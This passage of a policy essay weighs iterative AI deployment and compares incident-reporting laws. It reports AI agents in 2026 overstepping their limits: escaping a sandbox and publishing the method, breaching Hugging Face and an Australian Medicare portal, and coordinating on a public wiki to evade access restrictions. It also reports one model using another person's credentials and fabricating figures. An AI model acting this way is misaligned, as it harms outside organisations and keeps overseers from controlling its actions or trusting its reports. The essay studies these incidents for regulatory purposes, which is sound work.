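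OpenAI proposes to phase in CAISI's new responsibilities and calls for preemption once the federal framework is "in place", but a framework could be formally in place long before it works. The FRONTIER Act's July text has the same problem, because its bar on new state obligations would apply while the Under Secretary was still writing the rules and licensing the first IVOs.

The European postponement shows that this kind of gap can last more than a year, even when legislators know which standards they are waiting for. Congress could avoid it by leaving state laws in force until the Under Secretary has published the minimum requirements, enough IVOs have licences to give each very large developer a choice, and CAISI has completed some reviews on time. Developers would dislike having to follow two sets of rules for a while, but it would give them a strong reason to help the federal system start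 working.

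## Weighing the case for learning from deployment

Auditors and government testers can only look for problems that somebody has thought of. Some developers argue that the rest come to light when models are in use, and that the law should let developers learn this way. OpenAI releases successive models in stages and uses what it learns to make the next release safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

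Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the policy in November 2026, after the company's agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report, he called the incidents lessons and said that facing reality is the only known way to make the technology safe.

The argument for iterative deployment has four steps:

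1. Tests before release miss some of what a model will do, because users try things that testers did not imagine.
2. If a developer starts with a few users, harms appear while they are still small enough to stop.
3. The developer uses these findings to improve its safeguards, for this model and for later ones.
4. Rules should therefore permit staged release, and regulators should draw on the results.

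Hardly anyone disputes that deployment yields evidence, but it doesn't follow that early release is safer. A car crash yields evidence about seat belts, but nobody would stage one on a public road to get it.

Suppose a pilot release causes $2 million of expected harm and has a 30% chance of revealing a fault that would later cost $50 million. It prevents $15 million of expected harm, for a net benefit of $13 million. If more laboratory testing would have a 25% chance of finding the same fault, it would prevent $12.5 million without exposing anyone, so the pilot's advantage would be only $500,000, before counting the cost of the tests. If the pilot also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion disaster, it adds $100 million of expected harm, which far outweighs its benefit.

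Small pilots also miss rare faults, as short series of test runs do. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 conversations, a pilot of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of showing the failure. A developer can then widen access because the pilot went well, although it was unlikely to find the problem.

A release may also make competitors hurry, which could leave everyone less time to apply its lessons. The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that ChatGPT mattered mainly as a "starting gun" for spending on language models.

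### What OpenAI reported in 2022

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is an early account of what a developer learned from deployment. It covers roughly the two years after June 2020, when the company began offering access to its models through an API. An API lets outside programmers use a model while it stays on the developer's computers.

At first, OpenAI worried most about influence operations, covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It designed its early guidelines and detection systems around expected dangers such as misleading political content and malicious code. It later stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

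OpenAI also limited how much text the model could produce at once, because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. But in a pilot study of longer outputs, the limits had little effect on violations of the company's policies. OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading material might be the greater danger.

Academic benchmarks were a poor match for the misuse OpenAI saw. Some measured one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others lumped many problems together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although users ask a model to write things. The company built its own classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to detect content such as harassment and self-harm, and used them to filter its models' training data.

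These findings support the first three steps of the argument. A laboratory test alone would probably not have shown that so many medical spammers would turn up, and the company changed its safeguards in response.

But OpenAI was reporting on itself and gave few figures. It didn't say what share of users the "hundreds of actors" made up, how large the pilot study was, or how much misuse the new classifiers prevented. The company said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. It also admitted that its internal studies had often left it with more questions than answers.

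Detected misuse can also differ from actual misuse. Spammers send the same message thousands of times, while propagandists try to look like ordinary copywriters. Suppose there are 200 of each, and the company catches half of the spammers but only 2% of the propagandists. It will catch 100 spammers and four propagandists, and may conclude that propaganda is rare. OpenAI can learn from its data that it had overlooked some kinds of misuse, but not that its original fear was exaggerated.

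### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI had tried a staged release before the API. In February 2019 it presented GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full model because people might misuse it. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. An open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, compared the fears to those people had about Photoshop when it came out.

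OpenAI published the smallest version in February, a medium one in May, a larger one in August and the full model about nine months after the first. Between stages it gave outside researchers access, and by August four research organisations were studying both the latest public version and the unreleased full model.

Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The medium version scored 6.07, the larger one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

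In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described this episode differently, contrasting two views of how AI progresses. If capability arrives in a sudden jump, developers have to practise for that moment by treating weak systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. If capability grows continuously, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI now holds the continuous view and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

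Brundage, the first author of the 2022 account, had left the company by 2025, and he objected strongly. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that he called GPT-2's release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons each time. He said none of this had depended on expecting a sudden jump.

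The documents support Brundage's account of what the company did. In 2019 OpenAI called the release a test case of a full staged release process, and in 2024 it described the release the same way to a US government agency when arguing for iterative deployment. The company's motives are harder to establish, and Brundage has some stake in how people remember the decision because he took part in it. Still, OpenAI's two follow-up posts from 2019 discuss disinformation, propaganda and spam, and neither mentions a sudden jump to human-level AI.

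The history affects whether someone must prove that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Brundage feared that the company was setting a standard that would let it keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. GPT-2 doesn't justify such a standard, because if each model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, caution will look unnecessary about nine times out of ten, even if it was the right decision every time.

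Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, drew a more modest lesson in an essay that Willison (2024) quotes. He argued that people can be right about a danger and still have little chance of predicting when it will arrive. By the time he wrote the essay, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20, so delaying GPT-2's release had given people some time to prepare but could not have kept the technology scarce.

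GPT-2 is also weaker evidence for wide release than either side suggests, because much of what OpenAI learned came from researchers studying a model the public didn't yet have.

### Harm that nobody can undo

OpenAI could stop most of the harm from a spammer by closing their account, but closing an account achieves very little once a model has given someone workable instructions for making a pathogen. A single user in the first stage of a release is enough to cause that kind of harm, so starting with few users doesn't ensure that the harm will be limited.

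Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. He called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

A defender of staged release can reply that the developer chooses what goes into each stage, and can leave out the dangerous functions or admit only people it trusts. For example, OpenAI said in a 2025 statement that if the risks of a model became unacceptable, it might test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release something the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

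That is a good reply, but it requires the developer to know which functions are dangerous before the release that was supposed to reveal them. A company can learn from deployment which annoying or moderately harmful things its model does, but it needs tests, theory or very tight restrictions to have good grounds for thinking that the first stage can't cause a catastrophe.

Open weights make a deployment even harder to reverse. A developer that serves a model through an API can cut off a user, change a filter or withdraw the model. OpenAI (2024), for example, worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. For the same reason, thezvi thinks developers can responsibly be much more aggressive with iterative deployment when a model is closed than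 when it is open.

Open release also produces evidence, because academics who have a model's weights can examine how it works internally. OpenAI counts this among the benefits. A developer could try to get both advantages by serving a model through an API for some months, studying the misuse, and then publishing the weights. But API users have to work around the developer's safeguards, while people with the weights can remove them. A year with little misuse through the API is therefore weak evidence of what will happen after publication, unless testers have also tried retraining the model as an attacker would.

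Outsiders can get information out of a model even when they can only use it through an API. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just broken up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to build its own models.

### Lessons that may not carry over

Lessons from one model can help make the next one safe only if the two are fairly similar. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, since some new systems might differ greatly from their predecessors.

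A safeguard that worked for years can suddenly stop working. thezvi calls such shifts "phase changes" and lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1 among plausible past examples. He expects the most important ones to come when greater capability both defeats a safety method and makes its failure more dangerous.

OpenAI's experience supports part of this. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they ran, but the new one often kept looking for a way out. Someone who had spent years watching models stop would have wrongly expected this one to stop too.

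Progress from one model to the next can also be uneven. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra the company's most aligned model to date. OpenAI had built a test with tempting opportunities to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Within weeks, OpenAI had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Xataka, the new model failed alignment tests and carried on with tasks outside its scope without the user's permission.

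Laboratory tests have the same weakness, because testers also design them around models they know. OpenAI accepts that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The sensible response is to start again with a small stage for each substantially new model, and a smaller one the less familiar the model is. Tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had it, which suggests that lessons from earlier models and new tests work better together than alone.

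Smaller steps may be hard to arrange, though. In an interview described in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, Altman himself pointed to faster improvement between successive models. If capability doubles between releases, a company that wants to learn in small steps has to release more often or hold back some of the improvement.

### Who controls the evidence

The company that wants to release a model usually also holds the data on whether the release went well. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 statement was "marketing" and an excuse to release products before making sure they were safe.

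OpenAI has a commercial interest in deployment and has never hidden it. When it launched its API in 2020, one reason it gave was that sales would pay for its research. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI also decides who gets Astra's most powerful functions in this field, and it declined to name the organisations it had chosen.

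OpenAI also sets the standard for its own releases. In 2024 it said it would not deploy a model whose risk it rated High or Critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. In 2026 it judged that the safeguards on Astra, its first model with Critical cyber capability, "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The two tests might be equivalent, but an outsider has no obvious way to tell.

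Commercial interest can also favour safety. OpenAI began training InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow users' intentions for safety reasons, and customers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original. But according to the 2022 account, commercial interest and safety won't always align, because thorough evaluation takes time that a company could spend earning money, and because what suits a user may harm other people.

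Some evidence suggests that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to 凤凰网, it announced in November that independent researchers from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations would examine its models. These concessions count for more than assurances, but they are voluntary, and a company preparing to go public will face strong pressure to make fewer of them.

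A rule that relies on deployment evidence should therefore require developers to share that evidence with outside checkers. A checker would need to know how many people used the model at each stage, how many conversations the developer reviewed, what the developer was looking for, and how many problems a second reviewer found that the first had missed. Without this information, a report of little misuse may mean only that the developer didn't look very hard.

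### Failures before public release

Iterative deployment developed around customer use, but several of the serious incidents of 2026 happened before the models involved had any customers. The Hugging Face hack began during an evaluation. In a Fortune interview described by Mint, Altman said the hack caused OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. OpenAI apparently learned more from this accident in testing than from any product launch.

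OpenAI replies that internal use is also a stage of deployment, and its long-running model is the best recent example. The model behaved in ways that existing tests had missed while a limited group was using it under monitoring. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, since each action can look harmless on its own. It then restored limited access.

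To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. However, OpenAI published no catch rate, and a replay mostly tests whether a safeguard handles failures the developer already knows about. The case is still close to how iterative deployment is meant to work, since the fault appeared in limited use after tests had missed it, and the developer fixed it before wider release.

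But the model had also found a way out of its sandbox and posted its work on a public website. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other people had already seen and used the method. The damage was trivial, though it would not have been if the information had been more dangerous.

A staged release assumes that the developer controls how many people are exposed, which is no longer true once an agent escapes. Hugging Face was exposed without having agreed to take part in a pilot, and an inspector could not have judged its exposure from the number of authorised users. OpenAI also had weaker safeguards in development than in its product, and it believes that the ones it was then using for customers would have prevented the hack.

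Rules that start at public release would therefore miss some of the most important evidence and some of the worst risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides its precautions into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A regulator could use the same division. For the research stage, it could require containment that doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Learning from mistakes is a poor substitute for such containment when a failure could affect systems that other people own.

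### Releasing a model to vetted users

In 2026 developers began to adopt a narrower form of iterative deployment for their most capable models, giving the whole model, or its most dangerous functions, only to organisations they had checked. In April, OpenAI named iterative deployment among the principles behind its vetted access programme for cyber defenders (TestingCatalog, 2026).

Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's capabilities had increased so much, and said its findings would inform the release of later models and their safeguards. The first users were nearly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive programme, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

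Anthropic released a public version of Mythos, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Fable 5 has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. If a student asks it to find vulnerabilities in some code, it refuses and an older model answers instead, as Anthropic's head of product management for research explained in The Standard's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*.

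The arrangement has continued with Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model. Vetted security teams and life scientists can use Mythos, and everyone else gets Fable. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days for safety monitoring, so the restricted stage can produce evidence as well as limit harm.

OpenAI mainly restricted specific functions of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and programmers following within days. OpenAI (2026) called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Only the advanced cyber functions stayed restricted to a small group of testers, which Fortune reported included the US government and organisations that protect critical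 infrastructure.

Restricted release addresses some of the objections to iterative deployment. The developer can still withdraw access, a few hundred known organisations are much easier to monitor than millions of strangers, and defenders get time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tools. Restricted release is a sensible default for a model with a dangerous skill that is also useful for defence.

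It is less useful for learning about misuse. Vetted security teams are selected for being unlikely to behave like criminals, so their good conduct is very weak evidence of what criminals would do. They can reveal how capable the model is and whether it oversteps its instructions, but hostile testers still have to attack the public safeguards. A head start of a few days, which the first organisations had with most of Astra, leaves hardly any time to learn something and act on it.

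The safety of the public version also depends on how well OpenAI blocks access to the restricted functions. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, but about one in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI has further filters to catch such requests, though a determined attacker can keep trying.

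Somebody also has to choose the trusted users. Xataka complains that companies choose them by criteria no outsider can audit, and that restricted models are harder for independent researchers to check. It adds that limiting access protects a company's competitive advantage as well as the public. A law could address much of this complaint by requiring companies to publish their criteria, let rejected applicants appeal, and reserve places for independent researchers who aren't customers.

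### How much evidence a rule should need

Legislators also have to decide how much they must know before they regulate. Bommasani and colleagues, in their 2025 report for California's governor, discuss an "evidence dilemma" described in an international scientific report on AI safety. Early measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary. If governments wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave them unprepared or make harm impossible to prevent.

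Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful events. They also argue that evidence can include predictions of harm as well as harm that has already happened. People can predict, for example, that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. Simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries can all inform a rule. Their comparison with tobacco shows why governments shouldn't leave the research to the companies, since the suppression of independent tobacco research left consumers less able to choose.

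Stephen Casper and co-authors, however, warned in 2025 that demanding evidence first can delay rules. The delay can easily sustain itself. Much of the evidence about frontier models is inside the companies, so a legislature may need a disclosure law to obtain it. If opponents defeat that law by pointing to the lack of evidence, the legislature will still lack the evidence the next year.

The two positions are partly compatible, because a duty to produce evidence is itself a rule that a legislature has to pass before the evidence exists. They differ on what else to do before the evidence arrives. A cautious legislator could read the California report, vote for disclosure and postpone everything else until the results are in. The report's advice to focus on marginal risk could encourage this delay, since the danger a model adds to existing technology is very hard to measure before somebody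 has caused harm.

It makes more sense to require different amounts of evidence for different duties. A plausible risk should be enough to require a frontier developer to keep records of a staged release, because doing so costs little and a legislature can repeal the duty if it proves pointless. Holding a model back for months costs much more and should normally require test results or a specific argument about that model. Less evidence should be needed when the harm would be irreversible, because conclusive evidence of a catastrophe would come only after it had happened.

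The same reasoning suggests a condition for staged release. thezvi thinks iterative deployment can be great "if and only if" developers also use it to work out when to stop. A law could require a developer to record, before each stage, who will use the model, which findings would halt the expansion, and how it would withdraw access. Suppose a company plans to expand access from 200 vetted organisations to the general public, and has written that two serious escapes from the sandbox would stop it. If it then finds three, it can't justify expanding anyway by saying it learned from them.

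## Collecting reports of incidents

A company that has promised to halt a release after two serious escapes has to notice the escapes, admit they were serious, and count them. If no one else does this, outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its promise. A reporting duty requires the company to give some of that information to a public authority, which can also spot a fault that several companies have run into separately.

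Whoever drafts a duty to report incidents must decide what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom and how fast, what the public may see, and how to protect people who come forward. American legislators call a reportable event a "critical safety incident", but their definitions differ.

The table's California entries are based on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute. The New York entries are based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the FRONTIER Act entries on the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives. Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its core requirements as substantially the same as California's and New York's.

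| Text and status | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: in force | Access to, changes to or theft of model weights, causing death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises; loss of control causing death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risk, a suitable authority such as the police |
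| New York RAISE Act: **not yet in force** (1 January 2027) | The same four categories | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risk, a suitable authority |
| Illinois SB 315: enacted, **duties not yet in force** (1 January 2028) | Close to California and New York | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the state attorney general |
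| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, in use | Serious cybersecurity breaches; deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | From awareness: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| FRONTIER Act: **proposed** | Any unauthorised access to, change to or theft of weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; any loss of control; deception, as in California | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; for imminent risk, law enforcement |

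The EU AI Act itself requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code turns that phrase into numbers of days.

### Harm that has already happened

In California and New York, three of the four categories of reportable incident require that someone or something was harmed. Under those three categories, a developer doesn't have to report that a frontier model's weights were stolen, or that a model escaped the developer's control, unless someone was hurt.

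The category for catastrophic risk is also unclear. The statutes cover "harm resulting from the materialization" of such a risk, and a risk counts as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. They don't specify whether the harm itself has to pass that threshold or whether a smaller loss from the same kind of event would be enough. A company's lawyers will presumably prefer the first reading.

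Only the deception category can cover a near miss, meaning an event that did little damage but could have done a lot. An incident falls into this category if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and does so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

These definitions also undermine the 24-hour rule. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and reaches the computers that run a hospital's ventilators, but no patient has been harmed yet. The 24-hour rule applies only to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk, and a loss of control isn't a critical safety incident until it has killed or injured someone. The rule therefore wouldn't require the company to notify anyone of this emergency, unless the model had also deceived its developer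 in the way the statute describes. The drafters can hardly have intended that, and they could fix it by covering a loss of control that "causes or could imminently cause" death or injury.

The FRONTIER Act removes the injury condition for stolen weights and for loss of control, so it would cover the hospital case and many other near misses. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control". An agent that keeps working for ten seconds after an employee tells it to stop might count, and so might one that opens a web page outside its permitted list. A drafter could narrow the phrase by listing observable events, such as a model acting on a computer system that neither its developer nor its user had authorised it to touch, or ignoring an instruction to stop so that an employee had to cut it off.

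Incidents during internal use count in California, New York and the federal bill, and the reporting form in each must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. Large developers must also send the authority a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can specify that other schedule, while in New York the state office has to agree to it.

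### The German wiki

On 24 May 2026, OpenAI agents made their first successful edit to DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Over the next four weeks they left roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names. They left about 1,000 more on other sites, which is why some accounts give 17,000 posts and others 18,000.

The agents were working on timed research tasks and used the wiki to share answers, sources and ways around the restrictions on their access. In June a moderator noticed the posts and began deleting them, and backup pages appeared in response. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), visitors from OpenAI's network, browsing as a person would, first appeared on 21 June. The editing stopped the next day.

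The public learned of the wiki incident on 4 September, 74 days after the editing stopped, when outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the deleted pages. OpenAI confirmed the incident a day later. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known for weeks.

OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and written up cases in research publications, but had handled the breach at Hugging Face through its usual response to security incidents. A model is misaligned when it pursues an objective against its developer's or user's intent or the limits they set. OpenAI added that it was "past time" to define standards for reporting misalignment.

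The direct harm was small, and the moderator seems to have borne most of it. Still, a regulator would want to know that thousands of agents had found a place to communicate outside their developer's systems and had used it for four weeks. Under the definitions in the table, the regulator would probably not have heard about it.

| Text | Closest category | Does the wiki case fit? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Deception of the developer | Probably not, because the increase in catastrophic risk is hard to show |
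| RAISE Act | Deception of the developer | Probably not, for the same reason |
| SB 315 | Deception of the developer, if it follows the other states | Probably not |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to property | Not clearly, since the posts caused neither a known security breach nor measurable harm |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control | Arguably yes, since nobody has to be injured |

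The four American results also assume that the agents ran on a model large enough to count as a frontier model.

Only California's result has practical consequences, because SB 53 was the only one of the four American texts in force at the time. Three of its four categories don't apply, since the researchers' account describes no theft of weights, no injury and nothing resembling a catastrophe. The deception category is less clear. Two of its three conditions are plausibly met, because some agents shared ways to get around their restrictions, and they did so while looking things up on the web, which is not an evaluation designed to elicit deception.

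The dispute would be about catastrophic risk. OpenAI could point out that the agents were only swapping answers to research questions. The state could reply that agents doing something dangerous could have communicated the same way. If the state was right, and if OpenAI discovered the incident on 21 June, its report was due by 6 July. Both arguments are reasonable, which is a flaw in the rule because the company itself has to decide within 15 days whether it must report.

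The Next Web disputes OpenAI's claim that no clear standard exists for reporting misalignment, because OpenAI has signed the EU Code. But it concedes that the wiki fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. The Code therefore has much the same gap as California's rules, although European regulators wrote its categories separately and to cover a wider set of harms.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering the case, but OpenAI would have a defence there too. If its staff could have ended the agents' sessions at any time, OpenAI might argue that it never lost control. That defence would depend on whether "control" means being able to stop a model or actually knowing what it is doing, which the bill doesn't specify.

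### OpenAI's own framework

OpenAI published the promised framework on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six cases. The framework covers behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. An incident does not have to involve injury or catastrophic risk, so the wiki case would qualify.

Any employee can flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what remains unknown and whether anyone outside the company was affected, and decide whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

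| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | No fixed timetable |

The six cases show what the framework can add to the law. In one, a user asked a routine question about earnings figures in a California county. The model used someone else's access credentials without permission, still didn't find the figures, and made some up. In another, agents that were supposed to work only with local files uploaded the files to a public file-sharing site to exchange them. Neither case looks much like a critical safety incident, but other developers could learn from both.

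OpenAI's published incident reports describe what happened, any harm, and how the company discovered the behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI may publish a report before it has fully fixed the problem. Previously, it often waited to combine several cases in one report, or added them to the documentation for a new model.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered some of the cases, which show how long publication took under the old practice. OpenAI took 114 days to publish cases it discovered on 25 May, 69 days for one discovered on 9 July, and 38 days for one discovered on 9 August. The shortest of these delays was 27 business days, more than twice the new target for a minor investigation. The framework will be a real improvement if OpenAI meets its targets.

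It is strange, however, that OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for the most complicated cases, whereas the laws in the table set the shortest deadlines for the most urgent ones. The cases without a deadline include some that affect other organisations, and the Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach would have been one of them. A full account of such a case takes time, but a company can report within a few days that something happened and whom it affected, and add the details later.

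The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI's own staff decide what to publish. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI could test the framework the next time outsiders expose an incident by publishing when an employee first flagged it and which track staff assigned it to. If an employee had flagged it long before, the company would have to explain why it hadn't published it.

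OpenAI wants to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The newspaper adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported similar incidents months after they happened. A standard for the whole industry would therefore be more useful than one company's policy. In California, a company's policy can already be made partly binding, because a large developer that wrote its disclosure deadlines into its frontier safety framework could face a penalty for missing them.

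### When the clock starts

Most reporting deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident. A case in Australia shows that these deadlines don't protect against slow discovery.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI system accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on the date in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

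A 72-hour limit would have removed most of the second delay but would not have shortened the first. California's 15-day limit might have made no difference, because 10 September was within that limit if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August.

Legislators can shorten the delay between an incident and its discovery only by requiring developers to look for incidents, for instance by monitoring what their agents do on other people's systems and keeping the records. The form that SB 53 prescribes includes the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so an official who reads only the form can't tell how long discovery took or whether the report is late. Legislators could easily fix this by adding the date of discovery.

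The wording that determines when a reporting deadline starts also matters. Suppose an engineer finds strange posts, and a committee decides three weeks later that they amount to an incident. A company in California could argue that it "discovered" the incident when the committee decided. New York's wording makes that argument harder, since the 72 hours also run from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The FRONTIER Act uses the same test.

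A short deadline produces worse reports, because in three days a company may not know how its agent escaped or what it accessed. California, New York and the federal bill all let developers amend a report, which is a good solution. The law could also require an update after, say, 30 days, since a company has little reason to volunteer bad news it discovers after filing.

The Medicare case also shows that the law may not name the right authority. If SB 53 had covered the case, OpenAI would have had to report to an office in California, but it could still have delayed telling Australia. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, supports a separate duty to notify the victim. Developers would have to give prompt written notice when, during development or evaluation, a model gets past another organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys that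 organisation's protected systems or confidential information. He published this on 9 September, the day before OpenAI told the Australian government.

A duty like that is probably more urgent than a report to a regulator, because the victim can change passwords and warn the people whose records were exposed. But Lehane's version might not have helped the wiki's moderator, because posting on a site that accepts public edits doesn't necessarily involve getting past security controls. It also covers only development and evaluation, though an agent that a customer is using can do the same damage. A simpler rule would require notice whenever a developer has good reason to believe that its model accessed or changed someone else's system without permission, except in trivial cases.

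### Who reports, and to whom

All five texts put the main duty to report on the developer, which has the logs and knows which model was running. A hospital or bank that uses the model has no duty to report under the American texts, even though it may see the damage first. Members of the public may report in California, New York and Illinois, and under the federal bill. The wiki's moderator could have reported the incident, if aware of whose agents were involved and that California had an office that takes such reports. California officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

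The state laws set no obvious penalty for smaller developers that fail to report incidents. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, but its penalty of up to $1 million applies only to those above the $500 million revenue threshold. New York also requires every frontier developer to report but penalizes only large ones, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A small company that trained a dangerous model would break the law by not reporting an incident, but these provisions wouldn't let the attorney general fine it. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for failing to report covers every frontier developer.

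In California and Illinois, incident reports go to emergency agencies, which are used to answering urgent calls but have no particular knowledge of AI. New York is creating an office inside its financial regulator to receive them and will charge large developers for the cost. An office with its own staff and income is more likely to learn to tell important reports from routine ones, although nobody will be able to compare the results for some years.

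A developer could soon have to report a single incident to California, New York, two Illinois offices and the EU, with deadlines ranging from two days to 15. To reduce this duplication, California and New York can each designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as their own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's. New York requires the developer to send it a copy of each federal report at the same time. California doesn't, so it might no longer learn of incidents that developers now report to it directly. Sending one form to every authority at once would save companies the duplicate work and keep every authority informed.

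### What the public gets to see

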